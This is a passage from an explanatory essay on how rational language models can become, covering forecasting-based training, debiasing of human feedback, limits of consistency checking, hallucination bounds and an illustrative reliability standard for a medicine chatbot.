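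When the models kept generating and training on their own conclusions, they accepted the new sentence and adjusted related beliefs without losing much coherence. The changes went roughly in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but the errors were large and the results varied widely between runs. Betz and Richardson say the models are at most "noisy Bayesian agents".

The failed versions suggest that a developer who trains a model on a corrected fact should also train it on what follows from that fact. Training on varied synthetic documents does this to some extent. But the artificial language can express only the order of 200 objects, so the experiment could not test whether coherence in one subject carries over to another.

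### Training on how events turn out

Forecasts of real events can be checked once the outcome is known. A developer can collect questions about past events, give the model only information from before each event, and reward it for a good Brier score. Nobody has to decide which beliefs are warranted, and popular opinion affects the reward only if it affects the event.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B in this way. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat a Qwen model with seven times as many parameters on the researchers' own questions and on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

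In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let the model gather its own evidence during training. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and filtered out pages published after each question's cutoff date. Calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. In the same set-up, the trained model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, outperformed four widely used commercial models, including Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5.

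*AlphaBet* (2026) cites work by Bereket and Leskovec showing that GRPO, a common training method, can make a model overconfident. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. It then divides these rewards by how much the group's scores vary. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 90%. Slightly higher forecasts score a little better the nine times in ten that the event happens, and much worse the one time in ten that it doesn't. Under the Brier score the two effects cancel, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. But the division makes the rare large loss count no more than one of the frequent small gains, so the forecasts drift towards 100%. Afifi and colleagues used GRPO and still improved calibration, so the problem is avoidable.

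*FutureWorld* (2026) found that eight days of training on live questions improved forecasts in most of the subject areas it tested. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models became better at gathering information and reasoning in general. That is plausible, but the improvement was measured only on forecasts. None of these results establishes that the models became less likely to accept a myth or better at judging an old controversy that no future event will settle.

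Outcomes are also a noisy training signal, like the travellers' actual choices. There is no exact Bayesian reasoner for a model to imitate on elections and wars, so a developer has to compensate for the noise by using more questions.

### Discounting biased human feedback

The methods above add better judgments to the training data. Developers can also reduce the influence of bad judgments already there. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually choose between two answers, A and B. If *r* is the reward that the reward model (the one trained on their choices) assigns to an answer, it usually predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

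P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here β stands for how rational the rater is. If β is large, raters nearly always choose the better answer. If it is close to zero, they choose almost at random, so their choices carry almost no information about the rewards. Developers normally use the same β for all comparisons.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The new value is

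β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses much of its weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not the question, so a rater who avoids a trap still counts almost fully.

They tested this on Mistral-7B with the bias benchmark that Kraishan also used. They simulated the raters instead of using people, and had them prefer the biased answer a set share of the time. The original model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4% of the questions.

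| How often simulated raters preferred the biased answer | Unbiased answers, fixed β | Unbiased answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three times in four | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five times in six | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, a model trained on feedback that was 75% biased gave biased answers almost every time. The reward model learns that raters usually prefer the biased answer, and further training then pushes the language model to give the higher-reward answer. Ordinary training on human feedback can therefore cause a model to make a common human error almost every time. Real raters would probably not be this consistently biased, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

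The method can remove only biases that the judge recognises. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was at least 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it systematically identified the wrong answer as the biased one. The "unbiased" answers come from a benchmark and, as with other tests of bias, may not always be the rational ones.

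In one small test of transfer, Horter and colleagues trained a model on a different set of 205 questions, which covered eight biases including anchoring, and tested it on 100 anchoring questions from the main benchmark. The share of unbiased answers rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.3%. The test questions were worded differently from the training questions, but the model had already trained on anchoring. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports some transfer to kinds of social stereotype absent from its training examples, though reducing stereotypes is a different aim.

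The researchers also tested the model trained on the main benchmark on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Its score fell by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. They present this as evidence that the training did not harm other abilities. It is equally evidence that a large improvement in judgment on one set of problems did not change the model's acceptance of common myths.

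## Why complete rationality is out of reach and what good enough could mean

None of the corrections described so far makes a model right about everything, and there are several arguments that no correction could. Some of these arguments apply to any reasoner, while others apply only to language models and depend on how developers train them.

### The cost of checking every belief

A perfectly rational reasoner would never hold beliefs that cannot all be true. A truth table can check a set of beliefs for this by listing every combination of true and false for the propositions involved. In an example adapted from Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981), someone believes three things: if it rains, the dam will break; it is raining; and the dam will not break.

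| It rains | The dam breaks | "If it rains, the dam will break" | "It is raining" | "The dam will not break" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false | true |

No row has "true" under all three beliefs, so they contradict one another. A table for two propositions needs only four rows, but each further proposition doubles the number, so twenty need about a million. In a 1986 book with the same title as the article, the philosopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. After 20 billion years, it would still not have finished the table for 138 independent propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows.

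Computers can use methods that are faster than truth tables and often solve much larger problems, but no known method is fast on every set of propositions. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no method can settle every case for statements with "all" and "some", and better training data cannot remove either limit.

The limits rule out a guarantee of perfect consistency, but a reasoner may not need one. Cherniak argues that even trying for perfection would be irrational, because the time spent looking for contradictions is usually better spent on other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a similar point from the statistician Leonard Savage. Under the standard theory of probability, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

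### Minimal rationality and satisficing

Cherniak proposes a weaker standard called minimal rationality. A minimally rational agent draws some of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants and removes some of the contradictions in its beliefs, but not necessarily all of either. No finite creature could meet a standard that required every inference, but a person who drew none would not run from the dam, and nobody could predict their behaviour from their beliefs.

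Missing an easy inference is a more serious failure of rationality than missing a hard one. A contradiction between beliefs is also worse when someone is considering them together than when they are stored apart. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* gives the example of Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday. He hasn't connected the two facts, so when his diary shows nothing for Wednesday evening, he concludes that he is free. His beliefs are now inconsistent, but this is an ordinary mistake.

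The same distinction is useful for language models. It is worse for a model to contradict itself within one answer about a medicine than to give an answer that conflicts with something it told another user about chemistry. Contradictions within one answer are also much easier to find, since even a truth table for ten related claims has only 1,024 rows.

The exact minimum is harder to specify. Hoek explains why it can fail to work to require that a rational person believe every direct consequence of their beliefs, though this is a natural proposal. Those consequences have direct consequences of their own, and a long enough chain of easy steps can lead to a very remote conclusion. Unless the definition of "direct" prevents this, the minimal standard becomes the ideal one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related objection by asking what could guide the choice of any standard below perfection.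 Cherniak answers that the psychology of the particular reasoner can guide it, including the reasoner's memory and which inferences it finds difficult.

Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, used the word "satisficing" for choosing the first option that is good enough. A satisficing house buyer decides in advance what would be satisfactory and takes the first house that qualifies, whereas a perfectly rational buyer would compare every house on the market. A satisficing chatbot might check sources about two medicines until it was 99% sure that they were safe together, and then answer. Its reliability would depend on where its developer set that threshold and on whether it was right about 99% of the time when it was 99% sure.

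### Errors from error-free data

Learning from examples imposes a different limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none.

Their proof connects producing statements with judging them. Take a test made up half of statements from the training text, all true, and half of random errors. A model can serve as a judge if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The rate at which it then produces errors of its own satisfies

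error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgments) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

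Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from another's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many of the facts in a text appear only once, there are probably many more that it doesn't contain. The full theorem subtracts some small corrections, so for 100 million birthday statements, a fifth of them about people whose birthday appears only once, the minimum error rate is about 18%, minus δ.

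This result has little bearing on astrology or vaccines, which come up constantly in the training text. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it, too, appears often. Kalai and colleagues treat false statements in the data as a separate cause of error, so a developer could remove every superstition from a corpus and still have a model that invents birthdays. Heavy filtering could even make such inventions slightly more common, because deleting pages leaves some facts with only one mention or none.

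Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to a task, and developers can fix those. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Even for arbitrary facts, a model can avoid errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never make anything up if it declined to answer everything else. Such a system has a large δ because it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, but it can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. A model that admits it doesn't know somebody's birthday is less informed but not irrational, because rationality does not require knowing every such fact.

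Developers can teach a model after pretraining to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but common tests discourage this. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and leading models still often guess when they don't know. The researchers propose penalising mistakes so that guessing doesn't improve a model's score, and stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers.

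### Rationality as imitation

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a LessWrong forum post written when GPT-4 was new, accepts that language models can reason well but calls their rationality "incidental". When a model learns chess from records of games, pretraining rewards it for predicting the next move, whether that move wins or loses. A model that plays well does so because it has learned to imitate good players. On this view, a model that updates its beliefs sensibly is likewise imitating people who do, and it can start imitating something else at any time. The post's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to get angry with a user.

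Several commenters disagreed with parts of this. One pointed out that text often gives the result of some reasoning without the steps, so a model has to find its own way to predict the result. Its method need not resemble human reasoning and might be less brittle than imitation. The same commenter compared a model that behaves irrationally to a machine that sometimes breaks down, because the ability is still there and keeping it working is easier than building it from nothing. Another commenter found the conclusion unsurprising, since no computer could be perfectly rational.

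The author replied that failures probably become rarer as models improve, but that nothing guarantees they will reach zero. This claim is much weaker than the title suggests, and it is hard to dispute.

### What later training changed

The argument is about pretraining, and later stages of training have since changed things, as the author noted they might. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. This rewards the model for a correct solution even if nobody would have written the same one.

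AI's progress in mathematics also counts against the idea that models only imitate. One commenter on the post cited language models' failure to add three-digit numbers. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so they had no existing proof to imitate.

These results are better evidence of ability than of reliability. A program that checks proofs can reject failed attempts, so a system that often makes mistakes can still produce a correct proof. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets its first answer, which no program can check.

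Another test of the argument is whether finished models still behave like the people they learned from. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people judged whether words such as "bunkpunk" exist in English. The researchers measured how much probability various models gave to the participants' responses, then compared models that had only been pretrained with versions that had been trained further.

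Further training nearly always made models worse at predicting people. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are small, but the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Across all the models, the effect was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite the mental shortcuts that models learn from human text.

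But a model that is less like people is not necessarily more rational. Kraishan found that models' framing biases ran in the opposite direction from people's, which would also make the models worse at predicting human answers. The LessWrong post likewise predicted that AI irrationality would not always look human. Training can also make a model more like people again. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's responses in some experiments, became better at predicting their responses in new ones.

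Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, tried to measure how irrational models remain after this training. They define irrationality as the gap between a model's average score and that of a perfectly rational reasoner. In one test, an answer scored 1 if a judge preferred it to a reference answer, 0.5 if the two tied and 0 if it lost. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, trained partly with reinforcement learning on checked answers, averaged 0.497. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which stood in for the rational reasoner, averaged 0.713.

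That gap probably reflects the difference in size more than any irrationality. On mathematics problems, the researchers assume that a rational reasoner would always be right, so they count even a failure on an extremely hard problem as irrational, which Cherniak would not. The researchers' results do support the conclusion that training towards better answers reduces mistakes without eliminating them. Longer reasoning also helped, but by less and less, whereas Kraishan found that it did not reliably reduce cognitive biases.

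The imitation argument is therefore strongest where nobody can check the answer. Rewarding a model for answers that have been checked teaches it to get sums and programs right, but does not directly teach it how to respond when a frightened parent repeats a rumour about vaccines. In such cases, its behaviour still depends heavily on the text and human ratings it learned from.

### Whether models can judge their own information

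Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that correcting training data treats only the symptoms of a deeper problem. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, includes monitoring (noticing that information may be unreliable) and control (discounting it). They claim that language models lack both, so a model treats whatever it learns from as true by default.

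They attribute five faults to this lack. Models absorb claims from invalid sources, give too much weight to repetition, neglect base rates, prefer whatever is mentioned most, and confuse patterns in a whole population with patterns in its parts. A model that prefers whatever is mentioned most might name Leonardo da Vinci over Raphael as the greatest Renaissance painter, partly because people also write about Leonardo's science. Programming forums can lead a model to neglect base rates, because people who can answer a question post a reply, while those who can't usually post nothing. The model therefore sees many confident answers and few admissions of ignorance.

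Their example of repetition shows why removing false claims may not be enough. Three collections of text discuss whether a government should raise or cut military spending. Some arguments appear in all three and others in only one.

| Arguments | Counting each argument once | Counting every copy |
|---|---|---|
| For raising spending | 4 | 12 |
| Against raising spending | 6 | 10 |
| For cutting spending | 6 | 10 |
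| Against cutting spending | 4 | 12 |

The arguments favour cutting if each counts once, but a model that counts every copy would favour raising. All 20 arguments could be accurate, in which case a filter for falsehoods would not remove any of them. Removing duplicates would help only if the developer could also recognise the same argument in different words.

The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments. Other evidence suggests that the claim about monitoring is too strong. Scholten and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and colleagues, who trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. It predicted well on familiar kinds of task but had trouble with new ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model learned more from statements with a tag that had previously marked reliable statements, which is a simple form of control.

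Control does seem to be the weaker of the two. In *The SMeL Test*, models often identified a source as unreliable and then relied on it anyway. In the Negation Neglect experiments, models interpreted the warnings on false documents correctly when the documents were in a prompt, but learned the false claims when trained on them. Scholten and colleagues are right that deleting particular falsehoods would not fix this weakness.

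The right data can still teach a model something about judging sources. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model learned from its training examples which tag to trust. Scholten and colleagues suggest building each source's reliability into the numbers that represent words, but this also requires somebody to rate the sources. They ask how anyone could do this in advance for countless sources, and developers face the same problem when they filter or label a corpus. Still, they think the condition is easier to correct in models than in people, because developers can change how a model works.

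### A standard for a stated use

If perfection is out of reach, a developer has to say how reliable a model should be. Dennett asks what could guide the choice of a lower standard, and here it is fairly clear that the standard depends on what people will use the model for and what happens when it is wrong. The choice of standard doesn't change what counts as a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about arithmetic, whose rules are the same for everybody although a good teacher expects different things of children and adults.

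Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer adults' questions about medicines that people can buy without a prescription. It might set these limits:

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | At most 3% of the answers given |
| Unnecessary refusals | At most 10% of questions |
| Calibration | Answers given with 90% confidence are right 87 to 93% of the time |
| Rewording | The advice stays the same for 99% of reworded questions |
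| Severe errors | At most 1 in 10,000 answers |

The numbers are only illustrative. A real company would need doctors, pharmacists and patients to help choose its own, and should compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use, such as a web search or a leaflet. "Severe" also needs a definition, for example that following the advice would probably put someone in hospital.

Each limit prevents the company from meeting the others in a useless way. A chatbot that refused every question would make no errors, so refusals need a limit. A chatbot could also answer the questions in a test accurately but give different advice when a patient phrased them differently, so inconsistency needs a limit too. Calibration matters because users need to know when to ask a pharmacist.

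The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues can help decide when the chatbot should answer. If a wrong answer about the taste of a cough syrup does no more harm than a right answer does good, 50% confidence is enough. If a wrong answer about combining two painkillers does 999 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between large and small errors. They consider penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is less difficult for a company that has already settled on one application and group of users, but it still has to estimate the harm for each kind of question.

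Their rule also scores "I don't know" as zero, which is sometimes wrong in medicine. A person who asks whether an indigestion tablet will help with crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance. Here "I don't know" could do as much harm as a wrong answer, so the company should count it as a severe error.

### When good averages hide dangerous errors

The main objection to such a standard is that a model can be reliable on average and still fail badly in rare cases. Suppose the company trains its chatbot on rebuttals of myths about food and health. The chatbot then makes fewer mistakes about miracle diets, but it also becomes too sceptical and sometimes dismisses the true warning that grapefruit juice can make certain cholesterol drugs dangerously strong.

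| Per million answers | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Of these, severe errors | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total harm, if a severe error is 1,000 times as bad as a minor one | 34,990 | 1,014,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 97.5% to 98.5%, but total harm is about 29 times as great. Both versions meet the 3% limit on wrong answers, and the second fails only the separate limit on severe errors.

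The chatbot can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some users. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence. A tenth of those answers are to pregnant women, and only 72% of these are right, compared with 92% of the answers to everyone else (0.1 × 72 + 0.9 × 92 = 90). The chatbot is then badly overconfident with the users for whom a mistake may matter most, so the company should apply the calibration limit to each important group of users separately.

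Testing for rare errors takes far more questions than testing for common ones. If a chatbot makes no severe errors on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about 3,000 severe errors per million answers. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 questions without a severe error.

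Even that calculation assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, so it might miss an error that occurs only when someone takes an unusual combination of medicines or when a user insists on a false belief for several messages. The company should also search for such cases, with pharmacists who know which mistakes are dangerous and testers who argue with the chatbot. No search can find every failure, which is a reason to keep the chatbot's stated use narrow. For example, a chatbot approved only for advice about adults should refer a parent who asks about a baby's dose to a pharmacist.

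Rare errors also matter more in a model than in a person, because every copy of the model has learned the same things. A pharmacist with a mistaken belief about grapefruit juice endangers the customers of one pharmacy, but a popular chatbot that has learned the same mistake may repeat it to everyone who asks. The company therefore needs a way for users and doctors to report severe errors after release, and it should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the training data.
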